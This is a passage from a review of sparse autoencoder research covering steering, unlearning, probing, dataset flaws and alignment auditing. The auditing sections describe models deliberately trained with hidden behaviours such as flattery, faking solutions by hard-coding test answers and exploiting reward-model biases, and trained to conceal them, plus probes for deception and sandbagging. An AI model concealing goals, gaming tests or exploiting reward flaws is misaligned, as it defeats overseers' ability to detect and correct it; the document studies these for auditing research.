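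At several sites, latents selected this way steered about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had in AxBench. They still did worse than prompting. Prompting also scored higher than it had in AxBench, so the topics may have been easier, although latents scored almost as high as prompting on the rating for including the concept.

This result corrects the impression that latents hardly steer at all. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which they found a good latent, so someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good latent for it.

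### Whether readable latents steer better

Developers often choose autoencoders by how interpretable their latents are, so it matters whether interpretability predicts usefulness. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 latents. They compared each autoencoder's average label score with its average steering score, measured as in AxBench.

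Kendall's τ measures how well the autoencoders' interpretability and steering rankings agree. Without ties, it is the share of autoencoder pairs in which the more interpretable one also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Overall, τ was 0.298, which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs and disagreement on 35%. It was highest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and slightly negative for L0 values above 500. Each of these groups had only 15 autoencoders, so the differences between them are uncertain.

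Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steer well. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. Choosing latents with large changes raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. This gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they tried several groups of such latents and kept the one that steered best. After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

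An autoencoder's interpretability score is therefore a poor guide to how well its best latents steer. But the study compares averages over autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether a more interpretable latent steers better than a less interpretable one in the same autoencoder.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Because a model guessing at random would get about a quarter of these right, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma-2B-it, the chat version of a model that predates Gemma-2-2B.

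The researchers first tested a latent for natural selection and adaptation. On one question, setting the latent to zero made no noticeable difference. The model switched firmly to a wrong answer only when they held the latent at about −20 wherever it fired. The latent's highest natural value in their sample was about 11, and a ReLU never produces negative values, so this intervention removes the latent's contribution and also adds a large vector in the opposite direction.

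Farrell and colleagues suppressed 10, 20 or 50 latents in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, choosing ones that fired often on hazardous text and rarely on ordinary text. They compared this with RMU, a fine-tuning method that trains the model to distort its activations on hazardous text and preserve them elsewhere. Both methods could achieve similar amounts of unlearning. Suppressing latents did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, such as US history and geography, but seemed to raise the loss on ordinary web text less.

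Neither method clearly erases the knowledge. After RMU, Gemma-2B-it answered "A" to 62% of the questions, which suggests that RMU had partly disrupted how the model answers. Suppressing latents changes only the activations while the model runs, so the knowledge remains in the weights.

Farrell and colleagues also replaced the decoder directions with random ones, while still using the original latents to decide when to intervene. On Gemma-2B-it, the random directions worked as well as the real ones. The latents may have only detected biology questions, after which any large vector would have disrupted the answer. On the newer model, random directions worked much worse, so the decoder directions did matter there.

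Latents look better when compared with the model's own neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that partially suppressing latents removed concepts more precisely than partially suppressing neurons. Neurons are an easier baseline to beat than fine-tuning, so this finding doesn't contradict Farrell and colleagues' result.

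### Why DeepMind's team scaled back

Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results alone would not have changed their priorities. But linear probes had also done better in the 113-task study, Farrell and colleagues had found no advantage in using sparse autoencoders for unlearning, and *AxBench* had found them poor at steering. Known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity added to their doubts. The successes they knew of mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks, and they thought that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance in interpretability, good uses should have been easier to find.

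They therefore gave less priority to improving autoencoders, but kept using them as a tool. They speculated that the field had invested too much in the method. They recommended that researchers still working on it study why autoencoders fail at practical tasks instead of looking for slightly better reconstruction at the same sparsity.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a broader change in the team's approach by the end of 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

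This reasoning is good evidence against the hope that autoencoders would soon transform interpretability. It is weaker evidence about their usefulness in general, because in all these tests the researchers already knew what they were looking for, which is the situation where supervised methods are strongest.

### What the probing failures say about autoencoders

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with how the team interpreted its probing experiment. Marks argued that the experiment tests whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts. In this view, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into such concepts, so the failure should lower expectations of interpretability in general for this kind of task.

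If harmful intent depends equally on 100 features, for example, and the dictionary has a perfect latent for each, a sparse probe with 20 latents uses only a fifth of the evidence, while a linear probe on the whole activation can use all of it.

Nanda replied to Marks that the team had based its decision on all the evidence, but still defended the test. Nanda argued that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if they fail where linear probes succeed. Slightly worse performance would have satisfied Nanda, but the large gap suggested that the latents had missed the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the autoencoders were bad.

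Marks's argument is convincing for the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain the loss on reconstructions. If the dictionary and the latent values were perfect, the reconstruction would equal the activation, and a probe on it would do as well as the ordinary linear probe. The loss of 0.048 therefore comes from the autoencoder's errors, whether or not harmful intent is a simple concept.

Marks also argued that a linear probe isn't an interpretability method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. On this view, when such a probe outperforms latents, the task didn't require interpretability. This is partly a question of definition, but it matters in practice because a researcher who replaces latents with a probe may get a better classifier without learning anything about why the model behaves as it does.

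A fairer test, according to Marks, would have a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had done something similar with a classifier for professions, removing gender-related latents without using labelled examples of gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant suspected that researchers could usually get suitable labelled data if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

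In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried a version of this selection on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets from Apollo Research's work. They trained a linear probe on role-play scenarios involving deception. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports in which the model might conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

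They then split the training activations into their top 100 principal components. A language model read the examples at both ends of each component and rated how likely the contrast was to apply to other kinds of deception. A new probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. The best selection they found using labels from the test tasks scored 0.929 and 0.832.

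Interpreting directions and keeping the general ones can therefore make a probe transfer better, as Marks expected, though the gain on sandbagging was small. The result supports this use of interpretability but doesn't show that it requires latents, because the directions came from PCA, which needs far less computing than training an autoencoder. In the 113-task study, removing latents with irrelevant labels helped only a little.

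Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a lead researcher on the DeepMind study, compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms. Autoencoders can help people make partial sense of activations and suggest hypotheses, but Rajamanoharan didn't expect them to reveal the model's true directions. Rajamanoharan was also unsure whether they suggest better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to activations nor expensive training.

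Marks largely agreed, having already thought of autoencoders as an elaborate form of clustering. Marks also accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. The remaining disagreement was mainly about which tasks make a fair test.

### The case for better sparse coding

In March 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues defended sparse coding on different grounds. They argued that linear probes are also limited when features overlap, and that autoencoders fail because they do sparse coding poorly, not because sparse coding is the wrong idea.

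The limit comes from interference. Suppose a model has N possible features, of which k are present at once. Ignoring constant factors, the number of dimensions needed to recover them is

sparse search: k ln(N/k)

linear readout: k² ln(N/k) / ln k

With a million possible features and 100 present, the first formula gives about 920 dimensions and the second about 20,000. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so in principle a search could recover features that a linear readout could not. But these estimates are for recovering all the features, and a single classifier may need far fewer dimensions.

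Their experiments with artificial features give the argument some support. An older dictionary-learning method beat linear probes with up to 500 features, but not with thousands. With 100 features, it recovered them almost perfectly from about 1,000 training examples. Autoencoders didn't reach that level even with more data, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain their failure. The older method is also practical on a real language model. On Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, it beat a TopK autoencoder on all eight text-classification datasets, though these datasets didn't test new combinations of features.

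The harmful-intent experiment is difficult to reconcile with this defence. Its out-of-distribution prompts combined harmful requests with disguises absent from the linear probe's training data, which is close to a new combination of features, and the probe still had an AUC of 0.999. A better dictionary would have more chance to outperform linear probes where they fail, as they did on some of the lies that Moustafa and colleagues tested.

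## Finding things nobody has labelled

Training a linear probe requires labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. An autoencoder needs no labels, and its latents may include concepts nobody had in mind. In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this difference explains the method's mixed record. They think latents are weak tools for acting on known concepts but strong tools for discovering unknown ones.

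They sort the published results by what the researcher knows at the start. The researcher has to name the concept first in order to detect basketball players, steer a model towards a topic or remove its knowledge of biology. Autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on these tasks. Their successes came on open questions, such as which concepts predict how many people engage with a news headline. The answer can be an ordinary concept like surprise, which a researcher may not know predicts clicks.

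Peng and colleagues blame the losses in detection partly on the information that reconstructions leave out. But unlike a probe, a dictionary can produce a list of concepts to choose from.

Errors also matter less in discovery. Suppose a latent fires on 70% of headlines about protests and on few others. It would miss three in ten protest headlines if used as a detector, but it can still lead a researcher to wonder whether protests attract readers. The researcher can then have a language model mark every headline about a protest and compare their clicks with those of other headlines, without using the latent again. This check catches false leads, but if the dictionary has no latent for protests, the researcher may never think to test them.

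The best evidence for the argument comes from a hypothesis-generation study led by Movva. The researchers trained an autoencoder on vectors representing whole texts, picked the latents that best predicted an outcome, and had a language model label them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model directly, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly reports that using latents to find differences between datasets is cheaper and more reliable than using language models.

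These are real successes against reasonable alternatives, though Movva also co-led the position paper. The distinction between known and unknown concepts is less well tested than it looks, because these same results suggested it. New cases of discovery, compared against good alternatives, would test it better.

### Three flawed datasets

In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues took harmless prompts from the Alpaca collection and harmful ones from HarmBench. When they looked at the latents that best separated the two, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting questions and ignoring harm. The two collections also differed in other formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets.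 The researchers removed these differences before the final comparison.

Smith and colleagues didn't test whether a probe would have exposed the questions, and they weren't sure they would have noticed the problem using probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts by hand. Counting how often each character appears in the two collections is even simpler and should have worked. It takes seconds, and the question mark would be near the top of the list of differences.

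Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in one of their 113 tasks, distinguishing text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82. Its automated label, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", did not explain why, but the texts on which it fired showed that it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The classifiers read only the last token of each text, and the researchers found that the AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. This difference probably comes from how someone prepared the files, not from how ChatGPT writes.

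Afterwards they ran their logistic regression probe on about 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. Most of the top ten contained a full stop, so the probe had learned the same shortcut. Anyone who had made this list at the start could have found the flaw without an autoencoder. But people rarely make such lists for probes, while Neuronpedia already has one for every latent.

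The third flaw is in CoLA, a well-known collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent, from a dictionary of about a million, seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences and had an AUC of 0.76. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences that were labelled grammatical but made the latent fire. Many were clearly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences from CoLA, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels they reviewed.

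The 25% is probably too high. The latent and the vote both flagged "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as incorrect, but it is correct, if unusual, English. Linguists like to collect such sentences, and language models may misclassify rare constructions as errors. The latent also comes from a language model, so its agreement with the vote isn't independent confirmation.

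A logistic regression probe trained on CoLA's labels later led to the same suspicion. The sentences where its predictions most confidently contradicted the labels were also mostly ungrammatical, and "An example of these substances be tobacco" was in the top five for both methods. Researchers often look for labelling errors by sorting examples by how strongly a classifier disagrees with their labels, so a careful researcher could well have found this flaw first with a probe.

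On all the test sentences together, the latent and the probe matched the vote about equally often. The latent matched it much more often than the probe did on sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, but that doesn't show that the latent was better. There are only two possible answers, so matching the vote on these sentences just means disagreeing with CoLA. Random guessing would do that half the time, and a probe that had learned CoLA's labels perfectly would never do it.

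All three flaws were therefore first found using latents, but none seems to have required them. The probes look somewhat better than they were, because Kantamneni and colleagues already knew what to look for when they examined the probes. Latents also keep apart clues that a probe combines into one direction. In the same search, one latent classified fake news with an AUC of 0.968, and its label mentioned conspiracy theories and secretive organisations. Another had AUCs of about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics, which the researchers attributed to the length of the texts.

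### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Finding something wrong with a model is closer to what safety researchers want from discovery. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

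The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another language model write many different passages for the audited model to continue, and it didn't use activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

Latents did help with one model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with latents, which drew its attention to AI governance and criticism of governments. But two tools that didn't use activations reached 15 of 16. In another case, the latents included a good clue about programming competitions, but the agent still failed to work out that the model was faking solutions by hard-coding the answers to tests. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a better investigator might get more out of the same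 latents.

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, an alternative to sparse autoencoders that also works without labels. One copy of the language model receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Without this stage, some early runs ended in garbled descriptions even as the reconstructions improved. The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

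Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of its method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training text included documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Auditors with the method succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the method succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

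Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably raise the success rate in any version of this test. They had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

Latents had seemed more useful in the same game a year earlier. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's agent won 13% of the time on its own and 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many runs. The researchers described interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, as key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on text that included the documents about the invented study and failed with one trained without them, so the latents may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

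If so, ordinary search is a strong alternative. When auditors in the 2026 test could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented study, they often found the study almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The natural language autoencoder didn't help in that setting.

The comparison between the two kinds of autoencoder isn't entirely fair. Both copies in the natural language autoencoder start from the audited model's weights, which already contain knowledge of the invented study, while the sparse autoencoder has to learn its latents from activations on general text. The choice of layer also matters, since natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer described specific quirks but never mentioned reward models.

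The new method also produces false details, such as phrases that don't appear in the text, so Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for general themes. It takes a lot of computing as well. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took 36 hours on 16 high-end graphics cards, and describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of output. A sparse autoencoder needs little more than a matrix multiplication per activation, so it can cover every token of a long text.

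Latents can also help check the descriptions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a sum, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the answer through the model's latents and found one for "ends with 91" that was active while the model read the question.

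These audits count against the stronger form of the discovery argument. The auditors didn't know what they were looking for, which is when latents should be most useful, but other methods still worked better. The argument is more convincing for questions about collections of text, where a researcher can check each suggestion directly.

### A first project

A beginner can try this kind of discovery on GPT-2 small with 500 spam text messages and 500 ordinary ones. The model's small size matters little, because the aim is to learn about the data. Smith and colleagues suggest checking a dataset for flaws with a model that already has autoencoders before training anything on a larger model.

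To **train a linear probe**, you first set aside 300 messages for testing. For each message, you average the activations at one middle layer over all tokens except the first, whose activation is abnormally large. You also leave out padding, the filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long, because it would make the averages partly reflect message length. *A peek inside the black box part 1*, which describes a similar exploration of GPT-2 small, reports that latents specialised in one type of text showed up only with proper masking. You then fit a logistic regression on the other 700 messages and measure its AUC on the 300.

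Before opening the autoencoder, it helps to write down everything that looks suspicious without it. This involves running the probe on ordinary text and listing the highest-scoring tokens, reading the messages on which the probe most confidently contradicts the label, and listing the words and characters that differ most in frequency between the classes. The published cases lack this step, so it is hard to say what the researchers would have found without latents.

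**Listing the latents that differ most.** A beginner can score each latent by averaging its values over the same tokens, then dividing the difference between its mean on spam and its mean on ordinary messages by its standard deviation. Some latents will differ by chance. With 24,576 latents and a cut-off that an unrelated latent would pass once in 1,000 times, about 25 unrelated latents will pass. The beginner can then keep the top 20 and drop any whose difference disappears on the 300 test messages.

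When looking for surprising latents, it helps to check weak activations as well as strong ones, and not to rely on the automated labels. In the GPT-2 exploration, the specialised latents seemed to detect syntax more than meaning, so punctuation, capitals and formatting are likely to turn up. In spam, a latent for line breaks would be more surprising than one for prizes, and it might show that the two classes came from different sources.

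**Test one by ablation.** Suppose a latent seems to respond to phone numbers. If w is the probe's direction, d the latent's decoder direction and z̄ its average value on a message, removing the latent's contribution lowers the probe's score by

z̄(w·d)

With z̄ = 6 and w·d = 0.5, the score falls by 3, which would take the probability of spam from 95% to 49%. The probe therefore relies on this direction, but the direction may contain more than phone numbers. You can check by replacing the numbers in the messages with ordinary words, running the model again and seeing whether the probe's AUC drops. To find out whether GPT-2 small itself uses the latent, you would have to ablate it while the model runs.

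You can repeat this with a second dictionary by making the same list and looking for latents, or groups of latents, that fire on the same messages. If you use Joseph Bloom's and OpenAI's ready-made autoencoders, you don't have to train any.

A finding is a statement about the messages that someone else can check without an autoencoder. For example, 60% of the spam and 1% of the ordinary messages might contain a phone number, and replacing those numbers might lower the probe's AUC from 0.98 to 0.90. A pattern would be evidence that the latents helped if it wasn't already on the list of suspicions, appeared with both dictionaries and held up in a direct count. If phone numbers were already on the list, the result is still a finding about the dataset, but it isn't evidence that the latents helped.
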